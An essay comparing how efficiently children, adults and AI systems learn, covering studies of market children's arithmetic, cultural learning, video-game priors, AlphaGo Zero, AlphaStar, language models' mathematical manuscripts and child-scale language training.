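Children who are good at arithmetic in one setting may not be able to do it in another, though they should be if number words give people a general tool. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in India in a study published in 2025. According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*, they began with 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A researcher posing as a customer would ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. The children got such sums right 95 to 98 percent of the time by the second try. But on a standard written test, only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

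The researchers then tested children in Delhi, including some who went to school and had no job. These children did worse than market workers their age on market problems, but better on written arithmetic. In one comparison, 85 percent of the working children solved a market problem, but only 10 percent of the children without jobs solved one of similar difficulty when they had limited time and no pencil or paper. On written division and subtraction, 59 percent of the children without jobs were right, compared with 45 percent of the working children.

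The groups also used different methods. To multiply 43 by 11, the market children seemed to take ten times 43 and add another 43. Banerjee thinks the schoolchildren had "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". About a third of the market children could solve a word problem about buying two vegetables without aid, while fewer than one in a hundred schoolchildren could.

Children chose or needed their jobs for many reasons, so the comparison does not show that a market job would teach every child to do sums in her head. But the market children who could not do written division could clearly reason about numbers, and the schoolchildren could clearly follow a written method. Both groups had inherited the same number system, and what they could do with it depended on how they had practised. This is evidence against the idea that a learner will master a tool once she has access to it. Neither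 group's skill carried over well to the other's problems, which also weakens the claim that culture changes how people think in general.

### Are imitation and mind-reading learned too?

People learn to count and read from others. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that they also learn how to learn from others. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), a summary of her book, she says that imitation, language and mind-reading (working out what other people think and want) are cultural products. She calls these abilities cognitive gadgets because earlier generations developed them much as they developed tools, and children acquire them from the people around them.

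On this view, genes provide a starter kit. Human babies are more sociable than young apes, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have better general learning and memory. The rest comes from years of dealing with adults. Heyes uses reading as a model for how this could work, because it is fast and automatic and uses a specialised area of the brain, yet nobody is born able to read.

Heyes thinks that culture supplies the mind's ways of processing information, which she calls "mills", as well as the information itself, which she calls "grist". Her view differs from that of Tomasello and Herrmann, who think that children are born with special skills for learning from others. It also goes further than Boyd and Henrich's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

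Heyes uses imitation to show how she thinks a gadget develops. A baby cannot see her own face, so she needs some way to know which movement matches her father's smile. Heyes thinks she learns this from adults, who constantly copy babies. When the baby smiles, she sees a smile, and she gradually connects the feeling with the sight. If this is right, newborns should not be able to imitate. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore had reported in 1977 that newborns did imitate adults, for instance by sticking out their tongues. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found no imitation. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when the adult did something else. Meltzoff and others criticised the methods and argued that the same data did show some imitation, so the question remains open.

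Research on deaf people in Nicaragua supports Heyes's view that mind-reading is learned. The first signers in Managua had trouble understanding false beliefs until they learned signs for mental states. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* extends this to deaf adults who have only home signs. Without language, watching other people all their lives was not enough for them to understand false beliefs. Critics of Heyes's view point to experiments from 2005 onwards in which babies of about 15 months looked longer when someone searched for an object where she had no reason to expect it. Heyes thinks that simpler processes, such as surprise at an unfamiliar scene, can explain these results, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating some of them.

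Critics also accuse Heyes of choosing her evidence selectively, especially from twin studies. In a study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins, genes explained little of the difference between children in mind-reading, but other twin studies suggest a larger role for genes, including in imitation. Twin studies cannot settle whether these skills are innate or culturally learned, because they measure why people differ, and genes can affect how easily someone learns a skill that nobody is born with. Differences in reading ability, for example, are strongly heritable, though reading is a cultural invention.

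A harder question for Heyes is why natural selection has not made imitation innate. If imitation has been useful for thousands of generations, children who needed less help to acquire it should have had an advantage. Heyes replies that social conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up, so it is better to learn these abilities afresh. This reply assumes that cognitive gadgets could change quickly and in useful ways, which the philosopher Rachael Brown challenges in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*.

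Language is the weakest part of Heyes's case. The children in Managua turned their elders' gestures into something with more grammar than anyone had shown them, which is hard to explain if grammar comes only from other people. The apes raised in human homes also weaken her case, because they had human company and still acquired little of what Donald Kellogg did. Heyes can answer that they lacked the starter kit, but then the kit has to account for a great deal. In her response to the critics, she describes gadgets and instincts as the ends of a continuum and argues that experiments must determine where each ability falls on it. That position is sensible, but it is more modest than the claim that imitation, mind-reading and language are all simply learned.

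If Heyes is even partly right, the argument from the brain has a gap. A child who learns to count in a year or two already knows how to copy an adult, follow what the adult means and understand a correction. Her sample efficiency depends partly on these abilities, which a newborn's brain does not yet have. Engineers who copied only the brain's innate learning algorithm would therefore leave out part of what makes human learning efficient. They would have to give their AI the experiences from which children acquire these abilities, or supply the abilities some other way.

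If her critics are right and the abilities are innate, a copy of the general learning algorithm Byrnes describes might lack them, and teaching would not supply them.

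## How fast people learn when their prior knowledge is taken away

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies develop self-driving cars with data from millions of miles. But the teenager starts with a childhood's worth of prior knowledge, some from her genes and some from her upbringing, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the brain has a far better learning algorithm than any machine, though people often take it as evidence of that. Researchers can't erase people's prior knowledge, but they can set them tasks where it helps little, or build some of it into a machine.

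### Before the first driving lesson

A 16-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already been awake for about 93,000 hours, assuming 16 waking hours a day. In that time she has learned how a bicycle brakes on a wet road and what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. She has been a passenger many times, and she understands an instructor who tells her to slow down earlier. If her whole life counts as training, the 20 hours at the wheel are about a five-thousandth of it. She still isn't a good driver after those 20 hours. Teenagers crash several times as often per mile as adults, and a company needs its driverless cars to be much safer than teenage drivers.

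The size of the gap also depends on which driving data one counts. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving to train models for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The blogger Samuel Knoche gives two larger totals, about 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven by themselves and 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised driving system on. The table converts these miles to hours at an assumed 30 miles an hour.

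| Driving record | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 93,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the Waymo study | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 5 times |
| Waymo's driverless miles | about 7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla customers' miles | about 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting all 16 years of her life. Only the Tesla total is that large, and Tesla does not have to train on every mile its customers drive. But the Waymo study's figure is probably too low. Its models learned only to predict how road users would move and to plan a path among them. They were given the positions of cars, people and traffic lights, so they did not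 have to learn to detect them. Most of the teenager's 93,000 hours also had nothing to do with traffic. Allowing for all this, self-driving systems could have needed anywhere from a few times to a few thousand times as much data as the teenager.

Counting a person's whole childhood does not shrink the gap in language data between people and language models, because the usual figures already include it. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 210 million words by age 18. Knoche lists recent open models trained on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 70,000 to 190,000 times as much. The true ratio may be higher, since estimates based on recordings of small children suggest that a 12-year-old has heard only tens of millions of words.

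A child also sees, hears and touches things. Knoche estimates that by the age of 12 her eyes have sent her brain about 300 terabytes, around 15 times the information in a leading model's training text. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern thinks such totals mean little because the input is so repetitive, and Marie Heurtin's success without sight or hearing supports this view.

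### A video game with the clues removed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn a game. The player moves a small figure across platforms and ladders to fetch a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers recruited players online and did not tell them the goal. They then made versions that kept the layout and shortest route but removed or changed something players normally rely on. A new group of 120 people played each version.

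| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins or ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
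| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the main visual clues about objects removed | 20 or more | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

People had used the pictures to work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

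To check whether these versions were harder for any learner, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error and has a built-in reward for curiosity. The program did about as well as in the original game without the clues about what things were, where the objects were or where it could stand. It took nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has an assumption about visual similarity built in. So the other versions were harder for people, but not harder in general.

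People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or about 6,500 once the researchers had replaced the meaningful pictures. The program needed about 4 million either way. That is roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with their prior knowledge, and still about 600 times as many as they needed without it.

The rest of the lead need not come from a better learning algorithm, because even in the hardest version of the large game, players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that a game has a goal. The researchers made another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and could hardly finish it even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. On the other hand, some of the changes may have misled people as well as depriving them of knowledge. A player who assumes that any distinct block is worth visiting will waste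 time on decoys, unlike a learner without that assumption.

Prior knowledge can also make people miss things. In another small game, with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess and ended the game. A program that moved at random found rewards hidden elsewhere and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### A machine with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite and gave a machine some of the knowledge that people have. Their program, EMPA, starts by assuming that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that they affect one another only by touching, and that some of them chase or avoid others. It has to learn each game's rules.

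1. It scores possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, and makes them touch.
3. It uses the best set of rules to imagine the results of its actions, and works towards winning in small steps, such as fetching a key before going to the door.

The assumptions help because they leave EMPA far fewer possibilities to consider. With ten kinds of object, it can still describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. But a yes-or-no observation can rule out half of them, and 2¹²⁵ is about 4 × 10³⁷, so in principle around 125 well-chosen observations could identify the right game. A few hundred actions is therefore a reasonable amount of practice.

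The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games and beat them on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program without these assumptions, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA learned as fast as a typical person and won all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN needed 250,000 actions to win two levels and did not win the other three within a million.

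EMPA had some advantages it would not have in the real world. It received a list of the objects and their positions, and the games were written in the same language it used to describe them. Its assumptions therefore fit the games almost perfectly, and Tsividis and colleagues don't know whether the method would work as well where its assumptions fit badly.

EMPA's success depended on its deliberate exploration as well as its assumptions. When the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN. This partly supports the view that the brain has a better algorithm, because a learner also needs a good way to use what it knows. Still, the experiment shows that a machine with suitable knowledge and a way to act on it can learn at about human speed in one narrow setting.

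People have another advantage that EMPA lacks. They learn games even faster after watching an experienced player or reading the instructions.

### What evolution supplied and what upbringing supplied

Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's assumptions to evolution, development and culture, but don't say how much comes from each. Studies of babies can help separate these sources, because a baby a few months old has had little experience and hardly any teaching. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls a small set of early assumptions about objects, numbers, space and other people "core knowledge".

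In 1983 Spelke and Philip Kellman showed four-month-old babies a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its ends visible. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had expected a single rod. Later studies found the same in two-month-olds when the block was smaller, but not in newborns. Babies may learn to see partly hidden objects as whole during their first weeks, or their eyesight may need that time to develop.

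Experiments on chicks can rule out most learning as an explanation for their behavior. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a partly hidden triangle as their only companion. The chicks later preferred a whole triangle to one with a piece missing, although they had never seen a whole one. In chickens, at least, evolution can therefore supply the assumption that a partly hidden object continues behind whatever covers it.

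Other knowledge comes from experience. In a study by Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph, one-year-olds who had crawled for months stopped at a steep drop. One-year-olds who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge, and an adult had to catch them. 18-month-olds who could walk avoided the drop. Each baby had to learn what her own body could do, though nobody had to teach her that she could fall.

Culture supplies the rest of what a player knows. Ladders and keys are inventions, and so are video game conventions, such as the rule that moving up or to the right usually means progress. In Dubey's experiment, replacing the pictures with plain blocks, which mainly stopped players from using their knowledge of such inventions, made them about 2.4 times slower. Removing the other visual clues slowed them by a further factor of almost five. In this game, general assumptions about objects, which babies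 develop with little help, seem to save more time than knowledge of keys and ladders. The order of the changes could affect this comparison, though, and a game that relied more on cultural knowledge, such as one about tax law, would surely give a different result.

Dubey and colleagues also suggest that the earlier children acquire an assumption, the more it helps them later. Babies notice objects by about two months and group similar things at three to five months, but take until about 18 months to recognise objects quickly and to judge where they can walk. This order gives the idea some support, but the comparison covers only four kinds of assumption, and the game took almost the same time without the first as without the second.

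Driving relies on culture more than this game does. Traffic lights, lane markings and the rules about who goes first are inventions, and a learner who had grown up without them would need more than 20 hours to learn to drive.

Deliberate teaching may matter less than culture in general. Knoche doubts that a planned order of lessons explains why people learn so efficiently, since children pick up most of what they learn without one. A planned order has also brought little improvement to language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters. Knoche may well be right about speech, but hardly anyone learns to read or do long division just by being around people who can.

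### The dispute of June 2026

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), Knoche argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and deep learning comes from prior knowledge, the brain's size and replay. Replay means going over stored experience, and a learner with a good model of the world can also practise on imagined experience. He concludes that AI can become much more sample-efficient with fairly familiar methods, but that this will usually take more computation.

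Knoche's main example of learning from limited experience is EfficientZero V2, a program that played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. It beat the human reference score on 15 of them. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. He thinks people do better in such games because they already know what is worth exploring.

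Byrnes doubts that replay explains much about people. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number would still matter if all but a hundred of them had been simulated in the program's own model of the game. He adds that people stop paying attention to the world while they replay a memory, so replay takes the place of new experience. That argument is less convincing for sleep. Sleeping rats' brains replay routes through a maze, often much faster than the rats ran them. Nobody knows how much people learn this way.

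Knoche's argument about size starts from a well-known rule in AI, that larger models need less data to reach the same performance. He puts the brain at about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in one of the largest language models. Patel replies that size cannot make up for a gap of thousands or millions of times. His reply rests on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, in which a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens has the error

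E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The first term is error that no model can avoid, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited data. The effect of unlimited size can then be derived in three steps.

1. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α times the data term.
2. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without any increase in the total error.
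3. It therefore needs less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With Hoffmann's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5.

So even an infinitely large language model of this type would need more than a tenth of the data. This is a strong reply for text, if the formula still holds for models far larger than any researchers have tested.

The calculation works less well for cars because it assumes the best balance between model size and data. A driving model has to fit on the car's computer and may be much too small for its data. If its size term were nine times its data term, the same formula would give a saving of about 3,700 times. Knoche thinks cars are in this position because Tesla's current computer has room for at most about 32 billion parameters. The Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They found that, for the same training computation, the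 best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and they expect cars to benefit directly from further training. But they studied only prediction and planning, and a model that also handles vision may need to be much larger.

Patel also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of a language model's training. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored a trained network in the genes. But it may not have needed to, since EMPA starts with only a short list of assumptions, and these, together with its methods of exploring and planning, often cut the practice it needed by a factor of a thousand.

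Patel's best argument is about people who are already educated. A programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, even after a model has finished pretraining. The model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. Childhood cannot explain this difference in the same way, because the programmer and the model both already know a great deal.

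The evidence for it is thin, though. Patel cites job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on such data, but these show how much companies buy, not how much models need. Knoche notes that a model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Such learning normally lasts only while the text is in the model's context, whereas a programmer who learns a language still knows it a month later.

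Byrnes agrees with Knoche that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice (Byrnes's figure) with all of Waymo's data. His own argument accounts for the teenager's earlier life by imagining an AI that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. He says no known learning algorithm could become a competent driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

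Knoche answers that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, but he accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. He gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes's challenge allows, so even if Knoche is right, the model would not be learning to drive as a teenager does.

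### What prior knowledge does not explain

Nobody has shown why adults can learn a new skill from so little experience and then retain it. They may have a better learning algorithm than any machine, or they may have spent twenty years learning how to learn. The game experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because every player was an adult.

Gwern writes that neural networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people in narrow tests that put the two on a similar footing, yet still need trillions of words to become broadly capable. He doubts that choosing what to learn explains how children manage with fewer, since a child may watch the same video hundreds of times and often explores a new game almost at random.

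His own explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the brain can find general rules where today's networks memorise details because it is so large relative to the amount it experiences. He proposes testing this by training a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied dataset, in relatively few but unusually large steps. If he is right, the model should seem poor for most of its training and then improve suddenly, without having memorised much.

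## Machines trained with human knowledge and without it

Programmers can train one program on records of human skill and another without them, then compare the two, which nobody could do with children. The board game Go suits this comparison because people have studied it for thousands of years and recorded huge numbers of games.

### Go from random moves

The early AlphaGo programs, from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The following year DeepMind trained a program without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned through repeated cycles of self-play and training.

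1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might go on, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. The network learns to predict the moves that this search preferred, and the winner of each game.
3. The new network replaces the best one so far if it wins more than 55 percent of 400 games against it, and the cycle starts again.

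Searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network has a slightly stronger player to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than its opponent, so that result alone does not show that the human games were useless. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After about 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and used some hand-designed features. Its human start may therefore not be the reason it lost, but starting from human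 games gave no lasting advantage in either comparison.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, though, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Silver and colleagues write that humanity built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games, so the program may have played about as many as humanity had. It replaced cultural inheritance with more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

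It also learned in an unusual order. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that nobody had known. Beginners learn "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board, in their first lessons, but it learned them only much later in training.

The programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, a way to score finished games, and a network that matched the grid of the board. The rules mattered a great deal because the program used them to search ahead and work out what would follow from each move. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the large version scored 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules and played Go at least as well, though it still practised in a perfect simulation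 of the game.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in a blog post about AlphaGo Zero that its method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but the method has limits of its own. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that had learned almost entirely from self-play and was normally far stronger than any person. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a tactic researchers had used another program to find. Most human players would have seen the danger, but KataGo had apparently encountered too few such positions in its own games to learn about them.

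### Civilisation as self-play

Chollet argued, partly from feral children, that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky uses the example of AlphaGo Zero. He points out that human knowledge of Go is cultural too. Future masters grow up playing against better players, and even the most talented person would lose to a low-ranking professional if they had to invent the whole art alone. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless surpassed all of that knowledge in three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a general AI, which he calls "AGI Zero", could not do the same with human knowledge of reasoning and science. He adds that civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it did not learn from aliens.

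He challenges his opponents to explain why a machine could learn Go by starting from a database or through self-play, but could not learn general problem-solving in either way. Language models have since come close to the database approach, because pretraining gives them something like a database of civilisation to start from.

The second is harder because of the objection in *Limits to Learning* that the world provides far less practice data than Go does. Civilisation's equivalent of self-play took place in the real world, where a farmer who tries a new way of planting waits months for the result and may go hungry if it fails.

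However, free practice cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind also had it in a computer game where it still needed records of human play.

### StarCraft from human games

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program from 2019 that plays a science-fiction war game. A player gathers resources, builds an army and fights an opponent whose moves are mostly hidden. The player chooses from around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game.

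Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground troops. If it then builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so it learns to avoid aircraft. To discover that they are useful, it would have to build them and fly them skilfully over thousands of steps, which it will almost never do by chance.

AlphaStar got past this obstacle by using human games. It first learned to imitate good players from 971,000 recorded games. During its later practice, the researchers penalised it for straying too far from human habits, and sometimes rewarded it for building things in the same order as a particular person had. They called this use of human data "critical" to good performance.

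| Program | Human games | Practice against other programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | None | 4.9 million games in 3 days | Beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | None | 29 million games in 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |
| AlphaStar after imitation only | 971,000 | None | Better than 84% of ranked players |
| AlphaStar, final version | 971,000 | 44 days | Better than 99.8% of ranked players |

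At about ten minutes each, the human games amount to some 18 years of play. In practice, each of the twelve programs that trained together processed about 50,000 steps a second, used each step twice, and acted roughly every 0.37 seconds. Over 44 days, that comes to about 1,100 years of play for each program. Learning from the human games made AlphaStar better than most players, and the practice made it better than nearly all of them.

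In StarCraft, the program used human records mainly to learn what was worth practising. People playing Dubey's video game could work out what was worth trying for themselves, because they recognised a key in the pictures and knew to fetch it. A learner that has to work out for itself what to try needs more than plentiful practice, because most of its attempts will teach it nothing useful.

AlphaStar does not prove that human records are necessary in such games. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 beat professionals after practising against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. But its programmers passed on human knowledge in other ways. They designed rewards by hand, simplified some rules and wrote parts of its behaviour themselves, as Vinyals and colleagues note.

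### Are language models more than a library?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models learn from an enormous record of what people have written, but they have had no childhood. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that this makes them a way for people to use what others know. They compare the models with writing and print, which carry information between people, and with markets, which condense it. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although it leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

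On this view, an intelligent agent, unlike a library, can perceive and act on a changing world, revise its beliefs when they prove wrong, and set itself new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine might do this one day but deny that making today's designs larger will achieve it. They also expect large models to be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in their training data.

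The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik tested part of this idea with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023. They asked people and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base of a suitable size. In problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time and adults 95 percent. The models' scores ranged from 8 to 75 percent.

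Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to find out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. In September the foundation reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way.

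The model could not have found the solutions to these games in any text. OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, but the result still suggests that a model can use knowledge inherited from people to learn something unfamiliar. The result is weaker evidence of whether the model can add to that knowledge.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI offered evidence on this point on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts largely written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant, covering 372 groups of results. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions.

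Most of this still needs checking. About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

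If Sutherland is even roughly right, language models do more than transmit what people know. A correct proof of an open problem is new knowledge even if people devised every method in it, because human mathematicians also learn nearly all their methods from others. Farrell and colleagues partly allowed for this when they suggested that large models could find patterns and connections across human knowledge that no single person can see.

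It is less clear how much of the work came from the model. Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions, and suspect that the model itself generated some of them. If so, it may have done a little of what Farrell and colleagues mean by setting new goals. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

Earlier, in September, OpenAI claimed that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the result depended partly on knowledge passed on by other people.

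The manuscripts also have to be readable before they can become part of human culture. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He could not understand the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. A computer can check such a proof in Lean, but people can build on it only once somebody works out why it is true.

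None of this refutes the other half of the argument, that large models are not agents with purposes of their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* repeats that claim, calling it a "category error" to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. But it matters more to the question of culture that a machine can apparently take in much of a cultural inheritance as text, without an upbringing, and then extend it in at least one field, mathematics. That field is unusually favourable because its records are mostly text and a computer can check many of the results.

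### Language from a child's share of words

These models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they cannot show what a machine could learn from the amount of language a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests this by limiting the training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Even 100 million words is probably more than a 12-year-old has heard.

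Small models learn grammar surprisingly well under these limits. In 2023 the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models that had read trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time. But it scored just under 60 percent on a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and people, where guessing would score 50. A child of four knows far more about such things, mostly from seeing and handling them.

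In 2024 no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own simple versions, though pictures might still help. The organisers found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher, which supports Knoche's view that developers can make up for scarce data this way. In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford found similar evidence outside the competition. They trained several large models on the same 200 million tokens, roughly the number of words a person meets by 18, repeating the text many times, and then combined the models. They estimated that the usual method would need about five times as much text to do as well, so the gain is real but small compared with a gap of tens of thousands of times.

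In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text and added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher's feedback, which is a little closer to an upbringing. However, the teacher can be a large language model trained on trillions of words. Counting only the student model's own text therefore leaves out most of the text behind its training, just as the argument from the brain leaves out the contribution of earlier generations.

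### One child's view of the world

In a study published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on some of what one child saw and heard. Sam, an Australian boy, wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of these recordings, about one percent of his waking life, with transcripts of what adults said to him. The model learned to match each remark to what Sam was seeing at the time. Nobody told it which object a word referred to, or that words refer to objects at all.

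The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball" or "crib", and four pictures from Sam's recordings. It chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures scored 67 percent on the same test. When the pictures were new photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, Sam's model scored only about 35 percent.

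So a simple learner can connect some words with things from very little data, without inborn knowledge of words or of what speakers mean. That counts somewhat against the view that children need special social skills to do this. But the test covered only 22 words, while many two-year-olds know hundreds and combine them. The model also had an advantage over Sam, because it learned from transcripts in which the speech was already divided into words. And the recordings came from Sam's upbringing, so the words and pictures matched partly because adults had talked about the things Sam was looking at.

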